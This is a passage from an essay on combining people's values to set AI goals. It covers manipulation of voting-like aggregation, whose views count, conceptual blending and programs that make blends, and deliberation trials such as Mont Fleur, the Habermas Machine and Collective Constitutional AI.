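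| Candidate result | Average distance, honest reports | Average distance after six people lie |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, so remove it | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| Unsafe, but keep it | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| Safe, so keep it | 1.50 | 1.56 |

If everyone reports honestly, the dam comes down. But if six of the 25 pretend to believe that unsafe dams may stay, the dam stays. The result also includes the claim that the dam is unsafe, which the six don't believe, but they probably care more about keeping the dam than about the official reasoning.

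No choice of settings will remove the problem. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) cites Gibbard and Satterthwaite, who proved that when people may rank three or more outcomes in any order, any rule without randomness that lets each outcome win in some case is either a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a false ranking. Dietrich and List proved a counterpart for linked statements in 2007, showing that a rule is safe from misreporting only if it decides each statement separately and extra support never hurts a statement. CAV gave up deciding statements separately to escape List and Pettit's theorem. This makes its results consistent but also leaves it open to misreporting.

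Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study an AI that makes many separate decisions that need not fit together logically. They prove that a method prevents people from gaining by lying exactly when each person in effect gets their favorite item from a menu determined only by other people's reports. Two methods meet this condition. One holds a separate yes-or-no vote on each decision, which makes exaggeration useless because the vote ignores how strongly people feel. The other picks a person at random and follows that person's wishes.

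The 10 villagers with the burial field would lose the vote 90 to 10, and a random pick would give them only a 10% chance of saving it. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, which could save the field. But that method relies on how strong people's preferences are, so it works well only if people report that strength honestly.

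*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers a weaker standard, under which people may gain only a little by lying. That seems a sensible aim for CAV too. Before using a result, programmers could have software search for false reports that would have benefited the people who made them, and find the smallest number of people who would have had to lie.

If an AI follows the combined values of everyone alive, Baum points out, people could also change what it does by killing those who disagree with them, and this wouldn't break the rule. He argues that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to nature and future generations, so genocide has left those values underrepresented in any survey of the living. Loaded questions and propaganda are milder methods. Recomputing CAV as humanity changes keeps it up to date, but gives people a new reason to try these methods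 before each update.

### Whose views count

All these calculations begin with a list of people and a record of what each one thinks. Baum argues that designers have to make three ethical choices to get a result: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out their views) and aggregation (how to combine them). Goertzel's six open questions concern only aggregation.

Designers can't "let the AI figure it out", in Baum's phrase, because the AI would first need to know whom to ask. In human politics, people who already have a say have decided whether to include others, as when American men voted to give women the vote.

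Each choice about whose values count can change the result. Children under 15 make up about a quarter of humanity, and elections routinely exclude them. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive, but nobody can interview them. Counting livestock would presumably settle the farming example. If AI systems count, the owner of one could run a million copies and outvote a city. But if AI systems deserve a say, it would be unfair to exclude them only because there are so many.

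Measurement raises similar problems. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, at which later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which the future is worth nothing. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI would conclude that she wants speed if it watched her drive, but that she wants to save energy if it gave her a questionnaire. Under Goertzel's definition of volition as what a person chooses, her driving would be the better evidence, but under his variant for reflective frames of mind, the questionnaire would be.

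Baum is right that deferring to society doesn't excuse designers from ethics, but he goes a little too far in thinking this weakens the case for such methods over programming in a moral view. He grants that they can reduce how much designers impose their own views. Even if designers decide who counts, other people still decide much more than they would if designers wrote a finished list of goals. Designers can also run the calculation with and without each disputed group, so that everyone can see which choices change the verdict. Designers don't need to settle the disputes that leave it the same.

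### A separate world for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes avoiding the need to combine values. Superintelligent AI would give each person a simulated universe and keep adjusting it to that person's wishes, so nobody would have to accept a compromise in place of what they wanted. Two people could share a universe if they found values that suited them both, and could "divorce" if they stopped getting along.

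Yampolskiy admits several problems. Somebody would have to protect the real world, and the computers in it, from people who wanted to sabotage other people's universes. Nobody knows how living in a "fake" world would affect people, and he suggests it may be best to make them forget where they are. But that would go against the values of anyone who cares about knowing the truth.

He says the arrangement is better for everyone except people who want others to get less of what they want. But this exception covers many ordinary moral views, such as Maria's objection to the fertility clinic. Removing the clinic from her universe does nothing for the embryos in Tom's, so the AI would have to restrict Tom, deceive Maria or leave her wish unmet. The designers would also have to decide again who has standing. Someone who wants to rule as a cruel king needs subjects, so the designers must decide whether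 simulated subjects can suffer. And before moving in, people would have to agree on a rule for how the AI in charge of the real world divides energy and computing power among the universes.

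## Building a blend instead of an average

People who have to share one world may still find a way to arrange it that none of them had thought of. Goertzel and Pitt hope that CBV will produce such arrangements. They took the idea of a blend from the cognitive scientists Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who study how people make new ideas out of old ones.

### A race against a ghost

Fauconnier and Turner (2003), in *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning*, start with a report in a sailing magazine. In 1853 the clipper *Northern Light* sailed from San Francisco to Boston in 76 days and 8 hours. In 1993 two men in a catamaran tried to beat that time, and the magazine reported that they were "barely maintaining a 4.5 day lead" over the clipper's ghost. The sentence is easy to understand, although the two boats sailed 140 years apart.

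The two voyages are the inputs. They share an outline, a boat sailing from San Francisco to Boston, which Fauconnier and Turner call the generic space. The blend takes only some parts of each input. It includes both boats and their positions on the course but leaves out the 140 years between the voyages, so the boats set off on the same day.

New structure then appears in three ways. Composition puts the boats on the water together, which never happened. Completion fills in the scene from background knowledge, so two boats leaving together for the same port become a race with a leader and anxious crews. Elaboration, or "running the blend", means imagining the race unfold to see who is ahead. The reader can then apply the answer to the real voyages, where a lead of 4.5 days means that the catamaran has so far been faster than the clipper was.

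Some blends take their whole organization from one input. In a double-scope blend, both inputs supply essential parts of that organization. Fauconnier and Turner argue that such blends can resolve clashes between very different inputs, and CBV relies on this being possible for people's values.

### Farmers as guardians

Suppose one side in the dispute over farming sees farm animals as fellow sufferers and the other sees them as a livelihood inherited from their parents. Both could accept a more general description, in which a keeper looks after dependants. One blend that fits this description is guardianship, in which keepers owe their animals a good life and may take from them only what is compatible with it.

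| Side | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow sufferers | Animals' suffering limits what anyone may do to them | The demand that all farming end |
| Inherited livelihood | Families go on living off their animals | The freedom to treat animals as they see fit, and the income from methods that make them suffer |

Completion applies what people already know about guardians of orphaned children to the farm. A court can check on a child's guardian and appoint another one, so perhaps inspectors could move a neglected herd to a new keeper, which neither side had asked for. We can elaborate the blend by imagining a dairy cow that is too old to give milk. A farmer might send her to slaughter, but a guardian still owes her a good life, so the price of milk has to cover her retirement.

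Slaughter for meat is a harder case. One side may think it is acceptable to end a good life early if the death is painless, while the other thinks no guardian may kill a ward. Both could sign the sentence about guardianship and discover their disagreement only when a healthy steer is due for slaughter. Testing the blend on difficult cases before anyone signs would reveal such disagreements.

### Blend, average and bargain

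When the population was split 51 to 49 over farming, averaging the squared differences produced compromises that nobody held, such as 100 (animals suffer, but farming them is acceptable). Nobody started out believing in guardianship either, but it includes a rule about how to treat the animals, which 100 lacks because it only recombines answers to the old questions. In those three digits, guardianship would have to be written as 100 or 000, depending on whether it takes a position on how much animals suffer, and both would omit the keeper's duties.

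The two sides could also strike a bargain, such as closing half the farms, without either side changing its mind about animals.

| | Average | Bargain | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for farms | They carry on | Half close and half carry on | They carry on if the animals have a good life |
| Source of the result | A formula applied to people's existing answers | An exchange of concessions | A new idea built from both views |
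| Result for fish farms | None, unless somebody asks about fish | None, unless the deal covers fish | Keepers owe fish a good life too |
| Main weakness | Perhaps nobody has a reason to believe it | Either side may reopen it after gaining power | The two sides may interpret it differently |

A bargain leaves the two views side by side instead of combining them. *PopBlends* (2021), a paper on making blends with language models, draws a similar distinction in advertising. An advertiser could simply show Darth Vader holding a cup of ice cream. In a real blend, Luke Skywalker uses the Force to pull a french fry out of the ice cream, as he pulled his lightsaber out of the ice. But a bargain has an advantage when people's views are very different, because they can agree on which farms to close without agreeing on how to describe a farm.

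As the row about fish shows, a blend can cover cases that nobody discussed. This is useful, because an AI will meet many such cases, but it is also risky. For example, somebody who runs a copy of a person's mind on a computer is arguably a keeper with a dependant, so guardianship might forbid deleting the copy. That conclusion goes far beyond an agreement about cows, and an AI that drew it without asking anyone would be extrapolating people's wishes, which CBV is supposed to leave to the people themselves.

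### What Goertzel and Pitt add and what they leave open

Fauconnier and Turner's theory of blending describes how people understand things. Goertzel and Pitt apply it to worldviews that everyone will have to live with, so they add the condition that people accept the result. LessWrong's wiki entry on CBV describes a blend as a solution "with which no human would disagree", but Goertzel and Pitt require only partial agreement.

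They don't explain how to find out what is essential to a view. A farmer might name his income, his land, his work with animals or his wish to be left alone, and guardianship keeps only some of these. He may not know which matters most to him until somebody asks him to give one up.

They also don't show that a suitable blend exists. If one side's essential demand is that nobody kill animals for food, and the other side's is to go on raising animals for meat, no arrangement can satisfy both. Better discussion might persuade one side that its demand wasn't essential, but it might not.

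In other cases there are too many possible blends. A house and a boat can be combined into a houseboat, but also into a boathouse, where the boat takes the place of the resident. Similarly, a blend could treat a farmer and his animals as an employer and his workers. Cows and hens would supply milk and eggs in return for food, medical care and retirement. Because an employer may not kill his workers, this blend rules out meat, which a blend based on guardianship might allow.

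Fauconnier and Turner list principles for a good blend. For example, a blend should form one integrated scene, keep useful relations from the inputs, and let people work out what went into it. But these principles apply only "other things being equal" and often compete with one another. They don't determine whether a farmer should be a guardian or an employer.

### Programs that make blends

The European research project COINVENT tried to turn blending theory into software. In their paper on the project, *COINVENT*, Schorlemmer, Smaill and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't specify which parts of the inputs go into the blend or how new structure emerges. They built on the computer scientist Joseph Goguen's work, which treated ideas as formal theories and a blend as a colimit, a mathematical construction that joins structures along the parts they share and keeps everything else in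 them.

Keeping everything is a problem when the inputs conflict. If one side wants people to take nothing from animals and the other wants keepers to be free to do as they like, the colimit would include both demands. Goguen therefore allowed mappings that carry over only part of an input. *3/2-Institutions* (2017), which develops the mathematics of partial mappings, adds that a blend need not be a colimit.

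Schorlemmer and colleagues use a discovery by the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton to illustrate the need to drop something. Hamilton wanted an algebra for three-dimensional space, like the one that complex numbers provide for the plane. He ended up with the quaternions, which have four dimensions, and had to give up the rule that a × b always equals b × a. Many people would have called that rule essential to multiplication. Participants in CBV might also find that they can do without something they thought essential. Unlike Hamilton's algebra, though, their blend would have to be something people could live by, as well as something that works.

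Eppe, Maclean and colleagues (2018), in *A computational framework for conceptual blending*, describe a working program. It receives two ideas as lists of features, each with a priority, and proceeds as follows:

1. It renames features to match up counterparts, so that the resident of a house and the passenger on a boat become the same person.
2. It removes features that the ideas don't share, starting with the least important, until the two descriptions are identical. This gives the generic space.
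3. It combines versions of the two ideas from which it has removed as little as possible.
4. It uses theorem-proving software to look for contradictions, and tries versions with more features removed if it finds any.
5. It scores the consistent blends.

A house stands on land and a boat floats on water, so the program drops the land and gets a houseboat. Most combinations aren't this good. *An Argument-based Creative Assistant for Harmonic Blending* (2016), which applies a similar method to chords, includes two extreme examples of bad blends to show why such programs need a measure of quality. The measure used by Eppe and colleagues is:

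score = information + compression − imbalance

*Information* is the total priority of the features in the blend, where a shared feature gets the sum of its priorities in the two inputs. *Compression* is the same total, except that features from only one input count at half their priority. *Imbalance* is half the difference between the total priorities the two inputs contribute. A contradictory blend scores 0.

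To apply this score to farming, suppose both sides give a priority of 2 to the shared idea of a keeper with dependants. One side gives 3 to "suffering limits what keepers may do" and 2 to "take nothing from animals". The other gives 3 to "families live off animals" and 1 to "keepers do as they like".

| Candidate | Features besides the shared one | Information | Compression | Imbalance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
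| Guardianship | Suffering sets limits, families live off animals | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| End farming | Suffering sets limits, take nothing | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 13 |
| Farm as now | Families live off animals, keepers do as they like | 8 | 6 | 2 | 12 |

Guardianship wins easily, but only because of the priorities. If the first side raised the priority of "take nothing from animals" from 2 to more than 6, ending farming would win. The wording matters too. If the second side had written "families *keep* animals" instead of "families live off animals", an animal sanctuary, where families look after the herd and take nothing from it, would be consistent and score 19, and the farmers would lose their income. So the program can't discover what is essential to people, since somebody has to put that into the priorities and wording first.

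The program did well in music. When it blended the perfect and Phrygian cadences, two traditional ways of ending a phrase, its highest-scoring result was the tritone substitution, which jazz musicians had invented decades after both. Eppe and colleagues also used it to suggest lemmas (stepping stones in a proof) about lists, based on known ones about whole numbers. Musicians can play the new chords and mathematicians can try to prove the lemmas, but there is no comparable test for a blend of values. The researchers halved the imbalance penalty because this worked better for them, but that doesn't show that half is right for a moral dispute.

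Another way to score a blend is by how well it fits background knowledge. In *Coherent Concept Invention*, Schorlemmer, Confalonieri and Plaza represent concepts as points in a network, with positive links between concepts that go together and negative links between those that exclude each other. The program sorts the concepts into an accepted group and a rejected group. A positive link is satisfied if its two concepts are in the same group, and a negative link if they are in different groups. The score is the largest share of links that any sorting can satisfy. Combining a house and a boat without changes scores 0.84, and dropping the requirement that the house be on land raises the score to 0.9.

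With values, people would disagree about the background knowledge as well. A network that classes animals as property would probably rank blends differently from one that classes them as patients in someone's care. The three researchers also hadn't found a clear way to interpret the groups of accepted and rejected concepts, so people couldn't use even a high score to decide which of their old ideas to abandon.

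### Blends from language models

*Blending under deconstruction* (Confalonieri and Kutz, 2019) contrasts how easily people supposedly blend ideas with how hard it is to get a computer to do it. Language models have narrowed that gap and, in one test, reversed it. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) reports that test, in which 35 models and 75 people tried to blend unrelated things. Given Adam Smith and bacteria, one model described both as agents whose local signals create order without central control, and invented a "market colony".

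In the current version of the study, models found a shared description that fit both inputs 43.4% of the time, compared with 12.8% for people. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because items that people skipped counted as failures. The judges were three other language models, and even when all three agreed, they matched human judgments only 75% of the time.

Once a model had found a valid shared description, it produced a coherent blend 97.1% of the time, so the hard part was finding the description. Models often chose one that fit only one of the inputs. In the farming dispute, "captor and captives" would be such a mistake, because farmers wouldn't recognize themselves in it. A mediator could use a model to suggest shared descriptions, then ask people on each side whether a description fits them before using it.

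The models also repeated one another. Among the concepts they invented by blending, 37.3% shared at least two properties with another model's concept for the same pair, compared with 2.6% of those they invented by analogy. Five models recommending guardianship therefore shouldn't count as five independent opinions. Schapiro and colleagues found that people and models drew on different kinds of ideas, so a group using both would probably have more blends to choose from. But the study used pairs such as a blue whale and a mattress, and nobody in it had a stake in how they were combined.

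### Whether the theory explains too much

A Scientific American review of a book by Turner objects that he never shows how to tell when blending is not happening. If every idea is a blend, no observation could count against the theory.

Turner (2013), in *Challenges to Blending Theory*, answers a similar demand for evidence by saying that researchers find a pattern in one set of examples, such as grammatical constructions, and then test it on examples they hadn't used. He also thinks experiments are worth doing, though hard to design, and calls blending theory more a framework for research than a theory.

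This is a reasonable defense of the research, but it gives the theory little power to predict particular blends. "Dolphin-safe" on a can of tuna means that the fishing didn't harm dolphins, while "shark-safe" swimming means that sharks won't harm the swimmer. Fauconnier and Turner can explain both phrases and check whether new ones, such as "turtle-safe nets", follow the tuna pattern, but they can't predict which blend people will make from two worldviews. Goertzel and Pitt mention a hypothesis that blending is the "core algorithm of creativity", but Turner doesn't think blending is algorithmic. He regards computer models of it as only suggestive and illustrative so far.

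CBV can work without such predictions, since the participants only have to find a blend and judge it. The more serious danger is that a mediator could describe any outcome as a blend that captured the essence of both views, even if one side had lost. People can protect themselves by writing down what is essential to them before the discussion starts, so that if they later change their minds, which they may do for good reasons, they can see that they did.

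### The same search with new statements?

Goertzel and Pitt want a blend to be compact, harmonious and similar to each of the views that went into it. CAV already uses nearly the same criteria, so CBV might be the same search with new statements allowed.

As a test, suppose an interviewer returns to the population split 51 to 49 and replaces "animals should not be farmed" with two statements, that animals should not be farmed *as they are now* and that they should not be farmed *even by guardians*. The 49% who favor farming reject both. The 51% who oppose it divide into 49% of the population who accept both and 2% who accept only the first, because they would be content with guardianship.

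| Result | People who prefer it | Average distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Farm as now | 49% | 1.00 |
| Farm only as guardians | 2% | 0.98 |
| End farming | 49% | 1.00 |

Guardianship scores best on closeness alone, using an ordinary average, so CAV can select a blend once somebody has thought of it and asked people about it. But the calculation would be the same whether the other 98% considered guardianship a decent settlement or a betrayal, while CBV would require asking them.

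A program could produce some of the new statements itself. *Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening* (2017) deals with contradictions in ontologies, which are formal descriptions of how concepts relate. Replacing a conflicting statement with a weaker one preserved significantly more information than deleting it. A program might similarly weaken "take nothing from animals" to "take nothing that is incompatible with a good life", which is half of guardianship. Weakening wouldn't produce the inspectors or the cow's retirement, because those come from knowing what guardians do, but a language model could suggest them.

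CAV also treats people's views as fixed while the program searches. In CBV, people hear a proposal, argue about it and may come to want something different. A farmer who has always insisted that nobody may tell him how to treat his cows might like being called their guardian, and it would then be a mistake to aim for a result close to his old answers. CAV's programmers could interview everyone again after each proposal, and with enough rounds the two methods would be much alike, except that people in CBV can reject the result.

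## Running the discussion and deciding who must agree

People can reject a proposed blend only if somebody brings them together to consider it. Goertzel and Pitt don't set out a full procedure, but their paper contains enough suggestions to assemble one:

1. Invite people with radically different views who wouldn't normally spend time together.
2. Have them explore several possible futures in great detail, and talk about their feelings as well as their arguments.
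3. Have a moderator stop insults, so that people feel safe saying what they believe.
4. Have a facilitator summarize the views and point out where they still conflict.
5. Discuss those conflicts in another round, and continue until people agree that the blend keeps enough of their views.

In the dispute over farming, the participants would begin with concrete cases rather than the rights of animals. They might work out what would happen to one valley in the ten years after its last dairy farm closed, including who would buy the land, what would become of the cows and where the farmers' children would find work. Then they might do the same for a valley where the farms doubled in size. Goertzel and Pitt expect this work to create emotional bonds and to loosen abstract ideas that both sides hold too rigidly. They also hope for blends that nobody with only one point of view would have thought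 of. Some participants will still have to agree to disagree, but they should find out where their values differ.

Goertzel and Pitt worried that the internet of 2012 encouraged the opposite. It lets people with narrow interests find one another, which gives them less reason to talk to anyone else. Their example is the three hundred people in the world who want to communicate in predicate logic. Many popular sites also favored very short messages. Arguments on Twitter, which then had a limit of 140 characters, often ended with someone admitting that this wasn't enough room. Search engines and feeds were tailored to each user's tastes, so people seldom came across a serious challenge to their beliefs.

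One remedy they suggest is the Delphi method, which forecasters and policymakers use. Anonymous experts on a panel submit their views, a facilitator summarizes them, and the experts respond to the summary in the next round. An AGI facilitator could run a much larger panel and deliberately choose people who disagree. When the disagreement is strong, it could also start a deeper discussion among the people themselves.

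Goertzel and Pitt want the blend ready in time to shape the goals of the first powerful AGIs, so the discussion has to happen before there is an AGI to run it. A language model can run it instead, just as one can conduct the interviews for CAV.

Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, builds on Goertzel and Pitt's paper and adds techniques from professional negotiators. One is to look for the interests behind people's stated positions. A farmer who refuses all inspections may mainly fear the cost, which somebody else could pay. Another is to look for more options. Cox describes a class in which the philosopher Michael Sandel asked whether a doctor may kill a healthy patient to provide organs for four dying ones. A student proposed taking the organs of one dying patient to save the other three. Sandel remarked that this spoiled the point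 of the example, but Cox thinks teachers should encourage such answers. CBV needs them too, because people who can only choose between ending farming and leaving it alone will never arrive at guardianship.

### The scenarios at Mont Fleur

Goertzel and Pitt took the idea of exploring futures together from *Solving Tough Problems* (2004), a book by the facilitator Adam Kahane. They write that his method helped end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. The South African project took place in 1991 and 1992 at Mont Fleur, a conference center outside Cape Town. The government had released Nelson Mandela and legalized the African National Congress (ANC), but the first elections open to all races were still two years away.

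Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) contains the team's report and a later introduction about its effects. The economist Pieter le Roux assembled 22 politicians, activists, trade unionists, academics and business people. Kahane, who then worked for Shell, ran three workshops of three days each. The team began with 30 stories about what might happen in the next ten years. They dropped the implausible or self-contradictory ones, which left nine, and then reduced these to four.

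| Scenario | What happens | What the team wanted people to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | The government reaches no negotiated settlement and stays unrepresentative | A deal that leaves out the opposition won't last |
| Lame Duck | There is a settlement, but the transition is slow and indecisive | A weak coalition can't deliver what people need |
| Icarus | A new government takes over quickly and spends more than the economy can support | Money alone won't end poverty fast |
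| Flight of the Flamingos | The country grows steadily and includes everyone | A good outcome is possible |

The team published the scenarios in a national newspaper, made a 30-minute video and gave presentations to more than fifty groups.

Mont Fleur has a serious limitation as a precedent for CBV. According to the introduction, the participants did not agree on a concrete solution, and the core of such a conversation has no place "for positions or values". They had to convince one another that a story was plausible. They dropped one early story, in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa, because it wasn't plausible, regardless of whether anyone liked the idea. Mont Fleur therefore brought people's *beliefs* closer together but didn't try to reconcile their goals. A similar team could agree that closing every dairy within a year would ruin the valley and still disagree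 about whether the cows' suffering justified closing them.

Agreement about facts can still change what people try to do. The participants came to accept that armed revolution, continued minority rule, tightly restricted majority rule and socialism would all fail under the circumstances, which left Flamingos. They reached it by elimination rather than blending, but it gave people with very different politics a rough outline of something they could all want.

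It is much harder to show that the project affected the country. President F. W. de Klerk reportedly said "I am not an Ostrich" after hearing about it. Thought Leader, a South African blog site, lists among the participants Trevor Manuel, who later became finance minister, and Tito Mboweni, who later became governor of the central bank.

Galer (2004), in *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, reports that several writers credit Mont Fleur with changing the thinking behind the ANC's economic policy. One study that calls the project a spectacular success relied mainly on interviews with participants, who had reason to think well of it. Large companies were also presenting scenarios at the time, one set to at least 25,000 people and another to more than 45,000. Formal negotiations and dozens of other forums were under way too. We can't know what would have happened without the project, and Galer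 leaves its influence an open question. A 2007 Mail & Guardian article claimed only that Mont Fleur made "some contribution", which seems about right.

Critics doubt that the influence was good. Galer quotes Sampie Terreblanche, who saw the scenario exercises as part of an effort by business to keep its power and privilege under a democratic government. On this view, the left learned from the Icarus scenario to accept its opponents' economics, and the apparent agreement was partly a defeat. Galer finds some truth in this, though he thinks people's politics will determine whether they take it as a criticism.

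The team also left out the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in South African politics, and the team's report describes the exercise as the work of a "left-of-center group". Even if all 22 participants had agreed on everything, that would not have shown that Inkatha's supporters would accept any of it.

### Who has to say yes

Goertzel and Pitt state their acceptance condition twice. In the introduction to their paper, they require agreement only "to some extent", but in the later passage about discussion, they write that "everybody has to agree". The LessWrong wiki entry *Coherent Blended Volition* follows the stricter wording and requires the agreement of everyone whose views are included.

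The paper's two versions are compatible if everybody must agree at least partly. But "everybody" could mean the people in the discussion or all the people who will live with the result, and at Mont Fleur these groups differed in size by tens of millions. Agreeing that a blend contains enough of your view is also different from wanting to adopt it. A farmer might admit that guardianship protects everything he called essential and still prefer to farm as he does now. His response would meet Goertzel and Pitt's condition but contradict the wiki's claim that no human would disagree.

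Unanimity becomes unlikely as a group grows. If each person has a 99% chance of accepting a blend, independently of the others, the chance that all n people accept is 0.99ⁿ. This is 80% for a team of 22, 37% for 100 people and 0.004% for 1,000. With eight billion people, even a refusal rate of one in a billion would produce about eight refusals. People who talk to one another don't decide independently, so a good discussion could improve these odds, but eight billion people can't all take part in the same discussion.

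Requiring unanimity also lets any person demand something in return for agreeing. Suppose a new well would be worth $100 to each of 100 villagers, and all of them must sign before it can be dug. The last villager to sign can demand a payment, and the others would be better off paying up to $9,900 between them than going without the well. If several villagers realize this and wait to sign last, the well may never be dug. In CBV, people are supposed to judge only whether a blend keeps enough of their view, but nobody else can check whether they answer honestly.

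What happens before everyone signs also matters, because it can favor one side. If farming continues in the meantime, people who like it as it is can simply wait, whereas closing the farms gives the advantage to those who want them closed. South Africans faced a similar question about the coalition that would govern after apartheid. The governing National Party wanted it to be subject to vetoes, and the ANC wanted the winner to take all. The Lame Duck scenario was about when compromise turns into paralysis.

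There are several ways to count acceptance, and they treat silence differently.

| Rule | What a hold-out can do | What happens to people who never took part |
|---|---|---|
| All participants must say yes | Block the blend or demand a price for signing | They have no say |
| Everyone affected must say yes | The same | They block it without meaning to, because a baby or an unborn person can't say yes |
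| 90% of participants must say yes | Nothing, unless more than 10% hold out together | They have no say |
| 90% of everyone affected must say yes | The same | They count as refusing |
| Anyone affected may veto | Block the blend or demand a price for not doing so | Their silence lets it pass |

Requiring a threshold of agreement instead of unanimity stops a single hold-out from demanding concessions, but it also lets the majority ignore a small group. In the village where 10 of 100 people have buried their parents in a field, the road would be approved at a threshold of 90% but blocked at 91%. The same ten people could also lose every later decision.

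A veto seems to suit Goertzel and Pitt's condition best if it is limited to essentials. Each person could write down a few before the discussion and block only a blend that violated one of them. A farmer who had listed his family's income couldn't stop guardianship because he disliked inspectors. Somebody would have to limit the length of the lists, since people could otherwise call everything essential. Children and future generations would also need representatives who could object for them, which brings back the question of who has standing.

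A facilitator can also consider hold-outs without letting them block anything. Suppose five people rate two proposals out of 7. One gets 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and the other gets 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4. The first has the higher average, 5.8 against 4.6, but the second is better for whoever is least satisfied, because its lowest rating is 4 rather than 1. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), researchers from Google DeepMind mention an earlier system that could choose by either the average or the lowest rating. People would have a reason to exaggerate here too, since if the lowest rating decides, someone could defeat every proposal but their favorite by giving the others a 1.

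All of these rules assume that people can safely refuse. Cox recalls that the Athenians demanded the surrender of the weaker people of Melos on the grounds that the strong take what they can. If the Melians had signed to save their lives, the agreement would have been unanimous even though they couldn't safely refuse. Cox uses the case to warn about negotiating with an AI much stronger than we are, but it also applies to a tenant discussing farming with a landlord who can evict him.

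### Statements that a small group can sign

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system close to the AI facilitator that Goertzel and Pitt had imagined. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

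Each person first wrote a short opinion privately. One language model drafted many statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held an election using the predicted rankings and showed the group the top drafts. The members ranked these themselves, wrote private criticisms of the winner, and then ranked revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

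| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| The system's statement or a human mediator's | People preferred the system's 56% of the time |
| The revised statement or the first one | People preferred the revised one 64–68% of the time |
| Groups with every member on the same side | 22.8% before and 38.6% after, in the first of three samples |
| Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions | No change in agreement |

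The human mediators had training and a financial incentive, but they weren't professionals. When people preferred a human mediator's statement, their views also moved closer together. Mediation itself may therefore cause the convergence, with an AI mainly making mediation faster and cheaper.

It is hard to tell whether these statements were blends or averages. The system wrote new text each time, so it could have introduced an idea like guardianship. But when Tessler and colleagues placed the texts on a line from "agree" to "disagree", 96% of the group statements fell between the members' own opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first drafts gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, as an average would. Members' criticism of the drafts raised the weight to 0.36. A blend like guardianship would also fall between ending farming and leaving it alone, so the measurement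 can't rule out blends. Some statements may have been neither, because people can endorse a text as a fair account of what they still disagree about.

The trial offers some support for the acceptance condition. After 60.3% of rounds, participants said that their view hadn't changed. After 66.6%, they said that the group's statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They must therefore have given both answers after at least 26.9% of rounds. Together, these answers are close to what Goertzel and Pitt want people to say about a blend, although participants may have preferred the group's statement simply because it was better written.

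Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three weekly sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. There was some evidence of a shared shift on five of the questions. This is encouraging for CBV because eight billion people would have to talk in small groups, whose results would be easier to combine if the groups tended to move in the same direction.

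Later criticism has focused on what people's approval means. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary of a letter by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding design choices such as the ranking method. If so, some may have accepted a statement without checking whether it included their view. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe that Habermas didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. The paper concludes that endorsement isn't a sufficient measure, and that people must be able to trace, contest and change how a system has represented them. A list of essentials would help, since each person could check the statement item by item.

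*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing themselves. The simulated election would then misrepresent those people, even though it counted all votes equally.

The participants also never talked to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the trial, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who write privately may miss the chance to build relationships. Goertzel and Pitt counted emotional bonds among the main benefits of exploring futures together, so the trial tested the facilitator they proposed but little of the discussion.

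### Votes on separate statements

Other trials have aimed to set an AI's values directly. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the American public to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 adults proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and anything a list of principles couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements.

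The researchers didn't simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement s received a score:

score(s) = the share of group 1 that agrees × the share of group 2 that agrees × …

If everyone in one group rejects a statement, its score is 0, however popular it is in other groups. There turned out to be two groups, and the lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups would pass, and one with 85% support in both would narrowly fail.

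This protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose the 90 villagers who want the road vote for it and the 10 with the burial field all vote against it.

| How the software groups the villagers | Support in each group | Score | Road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 in one group and the 10 in another | 100% and 0% | 0 | No |
| Two groups of 50 that divide over other questions, with all 10 in the same one | 100% and 80% | 0.80 | Yes |

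A majority of all participants wasn't enough under this method, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies a little when it describes the method as a kind of majority rule. But the description fairly captures what happens to a minority that the software overlooks.

Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. Matching the number made it easier to compare the two constitutions and reduced the risk that training would fail. The cutoff wasn't based on any view about how much agreement is enough, so if Anthropic's list had been longer, the public's would have included less popular statements.

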